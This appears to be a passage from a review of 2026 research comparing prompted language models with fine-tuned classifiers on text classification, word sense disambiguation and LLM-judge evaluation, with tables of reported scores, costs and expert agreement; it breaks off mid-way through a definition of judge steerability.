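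In the widest test so far, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) replaced the classifiers from 24 research papers with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each possible answer. Jev received the papers' definitions of the labels but no examples. It matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a deficit of up to half a point as a match. Those 12 included only 4 of the 38 test sets where the original method had learned from the paper's labelled data, and all 8 of the others. Decision models from three other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave similar results.

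Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of the 24 papers because they expected them to be hard, so a prompt would probably replace more than a quarter of classifiers in general. They attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to labelling conventions that the label names don't convey. In one dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups as well as for literal incitement. In that dataset, 150 posts had this gold label, but Jev assigned it to only 85.

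When Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences that spelled out conventions, scores rose by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Completely rewriting the questions with the help of labelled data raised them by 14.4 points. Some conventions may be too scattered to fit into a sentence or two, or missing conventions may be only part of the problem and the labels may have supplied something else as well.

### Intent and emotion

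Small chat models have particular trouble recognising what a writer wants or feels. In March 2026, *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 English datasets, without tuning any of them on the datasets' labels. The best overall was a reranker, a model that search systems use to score a document's relevance to a query. Here the text was the query and each label's description was a document.

Qwen3-8B, a chat model, nearly matched the reranker of the same size and family on sentiment (average F1 of 0.90 against 0.92) and topic (0.65 against 0.66). It fell well behind on intent (0.48 against 0.70) and emotion (0.32 against 0.49). One intent dataset has 77 kinds of banking request, and one emotion dataset has 32 emotions.

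The reranker had no labels for these tasks either, so its lead cannot come from learning the annotators' conventions. The answer format may have made the tasks harder for the chat models, because they had to choose from a numbered list by next-token probability, without reasoning first, while the reranker scored each label separately. Aarab also left out all models above 12 billion parameters, and the averages cover only three intent datasets and two emotion datasets. The benchmark is therefore evidence about small models, and it doesn't show that frontier models have the same weakness.

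### When the prompted model wins

Törnberg's study is the best-known evidence that a tuned smaller model can lose to a large chat model. The task was to tell from a single Twitter message which of two main parties a politician belonged to. GPT-4, given only an instruction, was more accurate in all 11 countries tested than a BERT model tuned on 10,000 labelled messages. On American messages, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time and also beat crowd workers and two political scientists.

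A politician's party is a matter of public record, so the tuned model gained nothing from copying the coders' mistakes. General knowledge also helps with this task. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes a message praising a mother who might soon join the highest court. GPT-4 connected it with Amy Coney Barrett's nomination to the Supreme Court and correctly answered "Republican". BERT could learn that link only if its training messages contained it.

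The comparison was still somewhat uneven. The study's BERT version was trained on English text, while most of the messages from outside the English-speaking countries were in the local language. The two political scientists did not specialise in American politics. More importantly, the task had no codebook or rules for borderline cases, so GPT-4's success doesn't show that it would follow a researcher's unusual definition of "protest".

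Results on categories that researchers define themselves were more mixed. In *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (2023), supervised classifiers consistently beat both ChatGPT and open models at assigning simple yes/no labels to tweets from American news media. But Ornstein and Truscott found in pre-registered tests that few-shot prompts did better than conventional supervised methods on political texts, and about as well as expert coders.

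Direct comparisons with 2026 frontier models are still rare, and those available show near-ties. *NEPSEE* (2026) tested sentiment in Nepali and gave the language models the same instructions as the human annotators. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, but its lead over a tuned Nepali encoder was only 0.019 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.051). On anxiety posts, Huynh and Pham measured an F1 of 0.846 for a frontier model and 0.831 for a tuned encoder with 110 million parameters. They also cite Kermani and colleagues' 2025 study of the same collection of posts, in which tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.74 to 0.86. The frontier model, which is much stronger than that Llama model, came close to its tuned score without any labels.

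However, sentiment and anxiety are familiar concepts. None of these studies tested the strongest 2026 models on a scheme with many unwritten conventions, where tuning ought to help most.

### Tuning a large model instead

Researchers can also use labels to tune a large model, often with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. This makes the best use of a small number of labels. Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 training labels to try to close the gap between Jev's plain prompt and each paper's own method. Tuned encoders closed a median of 59% of the gap, and a LoRA-tuned Qwen model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%.

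A compromise that kept Jev's weights fixed closed 72% of the gap. An automatic search used the labels to rewrite Jev's questions, and a small logistic regression combined the answers into a final label, so the labels could also move the final decision boundary. A search typically cost $1.66.

Pecher and colleagues also found that larger tuned models came close to their full-dataset scores with only 10 labels. BERT and RoBERTa needed 750 labels to overtake these models on MRPC and 20,000 on SST-2.

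With enough data, a large model may gain little over an encoder. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) sorted patents into five classes. A LoRA-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.860, against 0.854 for an encoder specialised in patents. Another run of the same Llama setup reached 0.873, so the 0.006 gap is well within the variation between runs. Training was also less dependable for Llama, as four of its eight runs on two patent collections failed to learn the task.

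The large model was also much slower. On the same graphics card, the tuned Llama labelled about 2 patents per second, while the encoders labelled between 36 and 93. Yousefiramandi and Cooney recovered most of that speed by training a small model to imitate the large one, and lost at most 1.5 points of F1. The topic encoders for South Slavic languages were trained in a similar way. This method is useful when a large model labels well but costs too much to run, though the small model will also learn the large one's mistakes.

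### Cost, delay and control

In the South Slavic study, the tuned encoder took 0.02 seconds to assign a topic to a speech. Most chat models took between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, 30 to 70 times as long, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. The paper's text gives three to seven times for most chat models, which doesn't match its own measurements. Labelling a million speeches one after another would take the encoder under six hours and GPT-5 about 64 days, although users can send many requests at once.

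Encoders can be slower than prompted models on long texts. On the short texts of SST-2, Valdes Gonzalez measured typical delays of 98 to 147 milliseconds for encoders and 326 to 1,394 milliseconds for prompted models. But on full-length IMDB reviews, GPT-4o typically took 345 milliseconds, less than BERT (480) and RoBERTa (622), which ran on CPUs rather than GPUs.

The encoder's lower running cost covers the price of its labels only if it processes enough texts. Suppose a team buys 500 labels at $1 each. On AG News, GPT-4o with a plain instruction costs $276 per million texts and the most expensive encoder about $10, so the labels pay for themselves after roughly 1.9 million texts. Prompting has also become cheaper. At the $50 per million texts that Jev typically cost in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, the same labels would pay for themselves only after about 13 million. This calculation excludes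 the staff time needed to train and maintain the encoder. It also excludes test labels, which a prompted model needs too.

Some projects have to keep their texts in-house, for example because the texts contain medical records. An encoder can run on the organisation's own computers. Its weights also stay the same until somebody changes them, so a researcher can reproduce old labels exactly, whereas a provider may update or withdraw a hosted chat model. Valdes Gonzalez counts privacy and reproducibility in favour of encoders, but both apply equally to an open chat model if the organisation has the hardware to run it locally.

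| Condition | Prompting suits the task better if | Tuning suits it better if |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | They change often, or the labels mean what people would expect | They stay the same and include conventions that nobody has written down |
| Labels | There are only enough to test the system | There are a few hundred or more, and annotators applied them consistently |
| Knowledge | The answer depends on facts outside the text, such as who was in the news | The answer depends mainly on the wording of the text |
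| Volume | The job is a single batch of up to about a million texts | Millions of texts keep arriving, or answers have to come almost immediately |
| Shifting data | New topics and sources appear faster than anyone can label them | New texts resemble the labelled ones, or the team can regularly add labels and retrain |
| Privacy | The texts may go to an outside provider, or the team can run an open chat model itself | The texts must stay in-house and the available hardware can run only a small model |

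## Word senses, and labels finer than people agree on

A news report from the English village of Aslacton describes an old stone church standing "amid the fields". WordNet, an electronic dictionary that researchers use as a standard list of word senses, lists 17 senses for the noun "field". The first is a piece of land cleared of trees and usually enclosed, the ninth is an extensive tract of level open land, and another is a battlefield. Choosing the right sense is called word sense disambiguation.

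*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompt for this item. The prompt marks the word, includes a few surrounding sentences, lists the 17 senses with their definitions, and asks for the number of the best one. Lexicographers have since changed the gold label from sense 9, the open plain, to sense 1, enclosed farmland, so a model's answer of "1", previously marked wrong, is now correct.

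### Early results

In 2020, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the simplest version of this task, the word-in-context test, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Brown and colleagues gave it 32 examples, and it was right 49.4% of the time. They tried several other phrasings of the question without success, and suspected that the model was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text.

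Periti, Dubossarsky and Tahmasebi (2024), in *(Chat)GPT v BERT Dawn of Justice for Semantic Change Detection*, used the same yes/no question to study how words change meaning over time. One test paired tweets from different periods, and the other paired historical sentences. With its temperature in the lower half of the range, GPT-3.5 averaged a macro-F1 of 0.64 on the tweets with a few examples, compared with about 0.75 for BERT. On the historical sentences, it averaged 0.71 with no examples, compared with about 0.74 for BERT.

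Periti and colleagues compared BERT's vectors for the word in the two sentences without fine-tuning the model. They used the labelled training pairs only to choose a similarity cut-off, so BERT's advantage included a decision boundary fitted to the data. Labelled examples didn't give ChatGPT the same advantage. The web version scored 0.58 on the tweets with no examples, 0.57 with a few and 0.50 with the full training sample of 200. Each figure comes from a single run on 200 test pairs, so only the drop to 0.50 is large enough to take seriously.

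They also asked GPT-3.5 to rank 37 words by how much their meaning had changed since the 19th century. Its ranking correlated with human judgements at 0.25, compared with 0.65 for the best BERT-based system. This comparison was less fair, because GPT-3.5 had to answer from memory, while the task was designed for systems that read the words in historical texts.

Newer results are mixed. In *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), which covers slang and standard usage, GPT-4o given a few examples beat tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large at identifying the exact set of senses. On another measure, GPT-4o scored between 0.49 and 0.54 in three time periods, while tuned BERT-large scored 0.66 in the last period.

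### What a list of senses adds

The word-in-context question doesn't specify how finely to divide a word's senses. To see how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues added a list of the word's possible senses to the prompt. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on two datasets, one with broad senses and one with WordNet's fine-grained senses. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

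| Senses | No list | With list | No list, with reasoning | With list and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 74.9% | 81.0% | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Fine | 67.7% | 71.9% | 66.8% | 71.4% |

The list helped in every comparison. Zhou and colleagues caution that its definitions give the model information about the word, as well as showing how finely to divide the senses.

Written reasoning helped only with broad senses. When a model generates an explanation, it tends to focus on differences between the two sentences, which almost always exist. With fine senses, it may then treat a small difference in emphasis as a difference in meaning.

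The yes/no test is also harder than it looks because the model has to interpret the word correctly in both sentences. Zhou and colleagues had the same models choose the sense of a word in single sentences. With a list and reasoning, Llama-3-70B was right 97.0% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would interpret both sentences of a pair correctly 94% of the time, and it judged 95.3% of pairs correctly. Four of the other five models also did about as well on pairs as this calculation predicts, or slightly better. The exception was Mistral-7B, which chose the right sense 89.2% of the time but judged only 61.5% of pairs correctly.

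### Three sets of labels for the same answers

For most of a decade, the best tuned systems scored between about 79% and 83% on the standard English test of word sense disambiguation, which combines five older datasets. In 2022, Maru and colleagues published a corrected version with 4,917 items. Philippov and colleagues suspected that it still contained many errors, and that these now mattered more than the differences between the best models.

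Having experts check every item would have been too expensive, so they used eight variants of GPT-5.5 to find doubtful labels. They selected the 363 items where at least six of the eight variants disagreed with the 2022 label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed each of these items independently, seeing the word in context and the full list of senses, but not the existing label or any model's answer.

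A sense became the new label if at least two of the three lexicographers chose it. This settled 307 items, and in 211 of them the new label differed from the old one. The researchers removed the other 56 items. In 27 of these, at least two lexicographers said they could not answer, often because WordNet lacked the right sense. Its only sense for "mute", for example, was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness, but the text was about politicians keeping quiet. In the other 29, no two lexicographers agreed on a sense.

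Philippov and colleagues then scored each system's answers on the remaining 4,861 items against all three sets of labels. The answers stayed the same, so the changes in score came only from the labels.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
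| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| SANDWiCH (tuned) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC (tuned) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

The tuned system SANDWiCH beat all three frontier models on the original labels but trails them by about ten points on the newest ones. Its score fell with each correction to the labels, perhaps because it had learned some of the original annotators' habits, though the study did not test this. The three frontier models' scores are too close to rank them.

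### Whether the corrections favoured the models

GPT-5.5 had an advantage because it helped choose which labels the experts reviewed. It usually disagreed with the existing labels on the selected items, so correcting them could make few of its right answers wrong. The published figures imply that its answers matched only about 18 of the 307 old labels. The corrections turned 190 of its wrong answers into right ones and only 5 of its right answers into wrong ones. For ConSeC, those numbers were 113 and 79.

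The same figures imply that the lexicographers kept the old label over GPT-5.5's answer about 83 times. When they did change a label, they chose GPT-5.5's sense 90% of the time (190 of 211).

Some of that agreement could come from highlighting in the review tool. To make long lists manageable, the tool highlighted senses that the earlier annotation or the automated systems had considered plausible. An expert who rejected one highlighted sense might have leaned towards another highlighted one. The instructions warned that a highlight was not a hint, and the tool did not show the source of each highlight. Philippov and colleagues concede that they did not measure the effect, which would require repeating some of the reviews without highlights.

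They respond to the charge that the new labels favour GPT-5.5 by pointing to two other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro played no part in the selection, and Claude Fable 5 was released after it, yet the new labels raised these models' scores by 2.8 and 3.3 points, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8. (Claude Fable 5's content filter blocked 297 items, which Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.) These gains rule out a benefit specific to GPT-5.5, but not one that frontier models share. On the 307 reviewed items, the three models agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.79) than with the lexicographers (0.55).

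The 2022 corrections are better evidence because GPT-5.5 had no part in choosing them. They raised the three frontier models' scores by 6.3 to 6.9 points and ConSeC's by only 2.4. But those labels were public, so the newer models might have seen them in training. Philippov and colleagues argue that a model repeating memorised labels would have lost points when the labels changed, while GPT-5.5 gained. This argument is weak for GPT-5.5 because the selected items were ones where the model did not repeat the published label, and it provides no evidence about the other 4,554 items.

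Nobody rechecked the labels of those 4,554 items. To estimate how many are doubtful, Philippov and colleagues looked at five model families that had not been used to select the items. All five agreed on a sense other than the labelled one for 16 items (0.35%), and at least four did for 51 (1.1%). This method cannot find errors that the models share with the old annotators, and such errors would make every model's score too high. Finding them would require an expert review of a random sample, which the researchers say they plan to do.

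The order of the senses mattered very little. The prompt originally listed them from most to least frequent, so a model could have scored 61.6% by always choosing the first. When the researchers put the senses in random order, that strategy's score fell to 25.2%, but the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.23 points on average. The largest drop was 0.76 points, for Claude Opus 4.8. When a sense that a model had chosen moved to a new position, the model still chose it about 95% of the time.

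All of these scores are for choosing a sense from a list. They would probably be lower if the models had to define the word themselves or detect that the list lacked the right sense.

### Where the experts disagree

All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), was 0.537. These items were unusually hard, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably much higher.

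GPT-5.5 was right on 95.6% of the test overall and on 66.1% of the 307 hard items that remained in the test, which implies about 97.6% on the other items. The hard items make up 6% of the test and account for nearly half of the model's remaining errors.

Many of the disagreements were about very close senses. In one sentence, from a report on a court ruling, there was "no evidence" that passion had driven the jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", grounds for believing something. The third chose the legal sense because the context was a court ruling. Both readings are reasonable, and most readers would never need to choose between them.

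Philippov and colleagues therefore merged close senses and rescored the same choices without new annotation. They used their own merging scheme, Glite, and three public schemes from other researchers.

| Sense list | Agreement among experts (kappa, 363 items) | Average accuracy of three frontier models (307 items) |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet's fine senses | 0.537 | 66.3% |
| Glite | 0.740 | 87.0% |
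| Coarse Sense Inventory | 0.645 | 78.3% |
| WordNet supersenses | 0.683 | 80.7% |
| WordNet Domains | 0.575 | 81.2% |

Merging senses can never lower accuracy, because two answers that already matched still match. To see how much of the gain was automatic, the researchers merged senses at random 1,000 times, in groups of the same sizes as Glite's. This raised the models' accuracy on the hard items by 9 to 10 points on average, compared with 19 to 22 points for Glite's groups. About half the gain was therefore automatic, and the rest came from merging senses that people and models confuse.

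Glite gave the best results, but the researchers developed it for their company's language-learning product and disclose a commercial interest in it. They also report that Glite's groups match those in five professional dictionaries more closely than the public schemes do. Results with the public schemes support the same conclusion with smaller gains, so those figures are safer to rely on.

WordNet's fine sense distinctions don't explain all of the models' errors. On the 307 hard items, the average kappa was 0.60 between two experts and 0.55 between an expert and a model, a small but statistically significant gap. With Glite's merged senses, the averages were 0.805 and 0.812. The frontier models therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other on broad distinctions, but less well on fine ones.

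All the models made some of the same errors. For "negotiation" in "negotiation text", the three lexicographers chose the sense of the activity of negotiating, while GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude all chose the sense of a discussion intended to produce an agreement. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement among three people.

Whether to merge two senses depends on the purpose. A language learner can do without a separate legal sense of "evidence", but someone searching for descriptions of courtroom evidence may need it. But if experts can't apply a distinction consistently, a model's score on it is a poor measure of how well the model understands the text.

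### Better labels for training

Tuned systems learn from labels too, so Philippov and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 labelled words in SemCor, the standard training corpus. This cost $866, and the new labels differed from the original annotators' labels for 21.3% of the words. Relabelling with Gemma 4 31B, an open model, cost $155, and its labels differed from the originals for 21.9%.

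They then retrained three older systems on the new labels without changing anything else. They also trained Glite LENS, a new model with 298 million parameters. The table shows accuracy after training on the original labels and after training on GPT-5.5's.

| System | Tested on the original test labels | Tested on the 2022 test labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEM (2020) | 77.7% → 81.1% | 77.2% → 83.3% |
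| ESCHER (2021) | 79.6% → 82.4% | 79.3% → 84.8% |
| ConSeC (2021) | 81.6% → 84.1% | 82.3% → 87.6% |
| Glite LENS (2026) | 80.8% → 83.6% | 82.1% → 87.4% |

ConSeC had additional training data in the earlier comparison, so its scores differ slightly here.

The systems seem to have learned better distinctions rather than learned to imitate GPT-5.5. Human annotators wrote both sets of test labels before GPT-5.5 existed, so a system that had picked up GPT-5.5's peculiarities should do worse on them, but all four did better. Training on Gemma's labels also improved all three older systems, by nearly as much in most cases.

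The three older systems gained 12 to 18 points on the less common senses, meaning items where the right answer was not WordNet's first sense, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the other items. This suggests that SemCor's annotators had chosen the first sense too often and that the systems had learned to do the same. But no lexicographer checked the new training labels, so it is unknown what share of the 21.3% were real corrections.

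The design of Glite LENS keeps its running cost to about $0.13 per million words labelled, compared with $10,700 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. One encoder turns the word in its context into a vector, and another turns each definition into a vector. The model chooses the sense whose vector has the highest dot product with the word's. The definitions don't depend on the text, so the model needs to compute their vectors only once.

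On the 2026 labels it reached 90.5%, about five points below GPT-5.5. That figure may be a little too high because GPT-5.5 supplied the training labels and helped choose which test labels the experts reviewed. The researchers also used this test while developing the model, and they rely on the two older tests for their main claims.

Better labels and a newer design raised the score by similar amounts. Relabelling improved BEM's score by 3.4 points, measured against the original test labels, and replacing BEM with Glite LENS added another 2.6.

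### Rating how plausible a sense is

Annotators can rate how well a sense fits instead of choosing a single sense. In SemEval-2026 Task 5, a shared competition, systems read a story of about five sentences and rated a proposed sense of one word from 1 to 5. The gold rating for each item is the average of ratings from at least five people, so disagreement counts as information about the word instead of as error. In one story, a man who has been saving money says he will give his girlfriend a ring, and the ending mentions a piece of jewellery. The proposed sense of "ring" is "a characteristic sound", and its gold rating is 1.

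Wu, Markchom and Liang (2026), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, compared prompted models with tuned encoders. On 930 test items, GPT-4o's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.731 with human ratings, compared with 0.527 for the best tuned encoder, ELECTRA-large. The encoder had reached 0.644 on the development data. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to new words in the test, since the encoder had learned from a limited set of ambiguous words and did not generalise well to others.

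Their best prompt contained no examples. It told the model to judge the opening, the sentence with the ambiguous word, and the ending separately. The rating had to be 1 or 2 if the ending clearly contradicted the sense, and a 5 required the ending to confirm it explicitly. If the evidence was mixed, the model had to choose the lower plausible rating. GPT-5.2 scored 0.717 with this prompt and 0.635 with one that had five examples instead.

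This doesn't show that rules are better than examples in general. Wu and colleagues chose one example for each rating from items on which the annotators agreed completely. Such clear cases give little information about how to tell a 3 from a 4. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the instruction to judge the parts of the story separately.

*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. The team kept the instructions and rating guide the same and added similar stories from the training data, drawn from both clear and disputed cases. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.741 without examples to 0.746 with one from each of three groups and 0.755 with three from each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 0.674 to 0.706 with one from each group, but fell to 0.531 with three from each. Examples can therefore add a little to good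 instructions, though not reliably. The team also tuned two 4-billion-parameter models, whose correlations were at most 0.491.

The rules also caused some errors. In a story set in a library, the word "shelved" plainly meant placed on a shelf, but a model rated the sense "hold back to a later time" 5, while people gave it an average of 1.4. Wu and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on the ending partly caused this error. Their systems' predictions were further from the gold rating where people disagreed more (0.96 points on average, compared with 0.77). Their best system came only ninth in the competition.

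### The senses of "just"

Some words have senses that even a careful definition barely separates. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (Sheffield, Misra and colleagues, 2025) examines "just", which can mean "fair" or "recently" but also has subtler uses. In "She just drinks tea", it excludes other drinks. In "The lights just go on and off", it suggests nobody knows why. In "The soup is just delicious", it adds emphasis, and in "It's just a dog", it means there is nothing more to say about the animal.

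Ten open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, received definitions and examples of all six senses. One test used 90 sentences that a linguist had written so that only one sense was possible. The other used 149 sentences from film subtitles, which a team of linguists had labelled. Nearly all the models did much better than chance on the linguist's sentences, but on the subtitles, accuracy for the four subtle senses was 0.24 lower on average.

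Adding the two preceding lines of dialogue lowered accuracy further for every model except the largest, Llama-3.3-70B. Even that model did no better than 40%, which Sheffield and colleagues count as chance because 40% of the subtitle sentences have the sense "only", the most common one. Among sentences with one of the four subtle senses, 52% have the sense "only", so the chance baseline should arguably be higher.

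Sheffield and colleagues also asked the models whether two of the written sentences used "just" in the same way, without naming any senses. The models clearly separated the sense "fair" from the rest, and most separated "recently" to some extent. Only five models clearly separated any of the subtle senses, and they did so only for emphasis and "nothing more to say". The same method worked well for "bat" and "bank", whose senses are very different.

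The subtitle sentences are probably more ambiguous than the written ones, even though the linguists kept only those with one strong reading. In speech, intonation often shows which sense of "just" the speaker means, but a text model doesn't receive it. The researchers also compared the probabilities of the labels directly, so the models couldn't reason before answering. The study included no frontier model, and nobody has repeated it with one from 2026.

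## Where LLM judges miss differences of meaning

An LLM judge usually receives a question, one or two answers, and an instruction on what to judge. Some prompts add a list of criteria, a source document or a correct reference answer. The judge returns a score, a label such as "correct" or "unsafe", or its choice of the better answer. Most judge prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain no demonstrations. The decision usually depends on meaning. If the reference answer is that an airline's shares fell 4% and the model's answer is that they fell 14%, the judge's task is much like the one ChatGPT faced with news sentences in 2023.

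Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made the method popular with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where they warned that a judge that grades one answer at a time may miss subtle differences. Showing the judge two answers together makes such differences easier to find, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Grading six answers separately takes six grades, while comparing every pair takes 15 comparisons.

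### Whether an answer keeps the reference's meaning

A judge's task is easiest when it has a short correct answer to compare with. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina et al., 2026) used judges this way to score models on 1,543 questions about long conversations. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and chose one of four labels: wrong, incomplete, equivalent, or right in its key meaning but with unsupported details added. Only the last two counted as correct. The Russian version used POLLUX, a model trained as a judge, and the English version used DeepSeek-R1 with an ordinary prompt.

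A linguist examined the verdicts that differed from human labels. POLLUX had 77 of these (5.0% of the questions) and DeepSeek-R1 had 96 (6.2%), not counting some cases that the researchers excluded. In most of them, the judge was wrong about whether the answer kept the key meaning of the reference (50 for POLLUX and 87 for DeepSeek-R1).

DeepSeek-R1, which judged the English answers, accepted 36 incorrect answers and rejected 11 correct ones, while POLLUX, which judged the Russian answers, accepted 21 and rejected 37. These errors raise the English score by 1.6 percentage points and lower the Russian score by 1.0, so a model that did equally well in both languages would appear more than two points better in English. The figures don't show whether tuned or prompted judges are better, because each judge worked in only one language.

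### Missed errors and false alarms

Judges do worse when they have to find an error in a longer text. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026), annotators marked ten kinds of error in 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. One kind, "changed meaning", includes replacing "mushroom" with "tofu" or turning a question into a statement. Four LLM judges received the definition of an error with a few examples and had to find the sentences that contained it.

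The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries. This is the average of the share of faulty summaries that the judge flagged and the share of sound summaries that it passed, so guessing scores 50%.

| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a turn of the conversation | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Puts turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
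| Adds an outside explanation | 72.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Links the wrong things together | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Changes the meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

All four judges performed close to chance at detecting changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerated such changes more than the annotators did, since the annotators applied a fairly strict standard. Balanced accuracy can't distinguish a misplaced threshold from low sensitivity, because a judge that flags nothing and one that flags summaries at random both score 50%. The four judges date from 2024 and 2025, and Ramnath and colleagues did little to refine the prompts, so these figures may understate what a newer model could do.

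*JuICE* (2026) tested newer judges on cultural errors. In one example, a story set in Indonesia presents the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Two language models and native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh looked for errors in 1,050 responses. The final dataset contains 7,470 errors of culture, language or logic that every human validator accepted.

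The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of these errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged matched one, for an F1 of 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7 found only 36% of the errors, but 55% of its flags were correct. The six best judges found between 38% and 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the cases where a response left out essential cultural context. Omissions are harder to find because the judge has to come up with the missing context itself instead of checking a statement in the response.

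Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors, because the dataset does not list every error. The human annotators also missed many. They marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, compared with 7.1 in the final dataset, so they must have confirmed many errors only after a model flagged them.

Judges can also flag far too much. In *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark errors in translations. On Chinese-to-English texts, it flagged about 70% of the wording that human annotators had marked as wrong, but only 12% of what it flagged was wording they had marked. From English to German, the figures were 57% and 14%. Part of the mismatch is probably because annotators often disagree about what to mark. On four other language pairs in 2025, one annotator's markings matched another's with an F1 of only 0.12 to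 0.35. GPT-5.5's F1 scores of 0.21 and 0.23 fall within that range.

No single correction for strictness will therefore work for every judge and task. An instruction to be stricter might have helped DeepSeek-R1 with short answers but would probably have made GPT-5.5 worse at marking translations.

### When the evidence is missing from the prompt

An LLM judge cannot find some errors from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that had to look up the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to determine the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

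Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho repeated this comparison on seven public benchmarks, changing only what the judge was shown. On a benchmark of statements to be checked against source documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Using a judge that cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest did not make up for a missing source. On another benchmark, the most capable judge had an F1 of 0.22 without the source, while a mid-priced judge had 0.34 with it.

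The judges found 98% as many errors with only the most relevant 11% of the source as they did with the whole document. Adding ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

Seeing a reference answer helped LLM judges on questions with a single correct answer, but not on news summaries, where many different summaries can be good. Judges that saw one correct summary instead of the article did no better than judges that saw neither. Showing the reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. The judges presumably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

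Feedback from a badly informed judge can also make a model's answers worse. In one test, a model initially met 84% of the constraints it was given. After it revised its answers using reports from a judge that had not been given the task, it met only 70%. A model told only to revise met 87%. A deployed judge would normally have the user's request, but the drop was nearly as large when the judge had the request without the constraints. This can happen when a developer puts the constraints in a separate system prompt.

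Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from a theory of control systems failed. The measured effect of the source does not depend on that theory and is large on several benchmarks.

### When the policy changes and the verdict does not

A judge may have all the evidence and still apply the wrong standard. This matters for safety judges, which decide whether a request or reply is harmful, because organisations have different policies. A news organisation may need to allow descriptions of violence that a general chatbot would restrict.

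Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, three of them tuned specifically for safety. They measured separately whether a verdict changes when the judge gets new information and whether it changes when the policy does. The first measure is context-sensitivity:

Sensᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ 1{ fᵢ(xₙ + cₙ | s) ≠ fᵢ(xₙ | s) }

Here fᵢ(xₙ | s) is judge i's verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", on request xₙ under policy s, and cₙ explains an unfamiliar term in the request. 1{…} equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. If a judge changes its verdict on 60 of 200 requests, its sensitivity is 0.30.

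The explanations never changed the correct label, so a judge that was right on every request from the start should have a sensitivity of 0. High sensitivity is good only if the changes correct mistakes, so Alloula and colleagues also measured accuracy and F1.

On 194 English requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, the explanations raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. They gave no consistent benefit on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, probably because most judges already knew the terms. The judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of those requests. They changed it more often when a request contained rare words, which fits the idea that new evidence has more effect on a weak prior. Explanations taken from other requests had little effect on F1.

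The second measure, steerability, keeps the request the same and replaces policy s with a different policy, s′:

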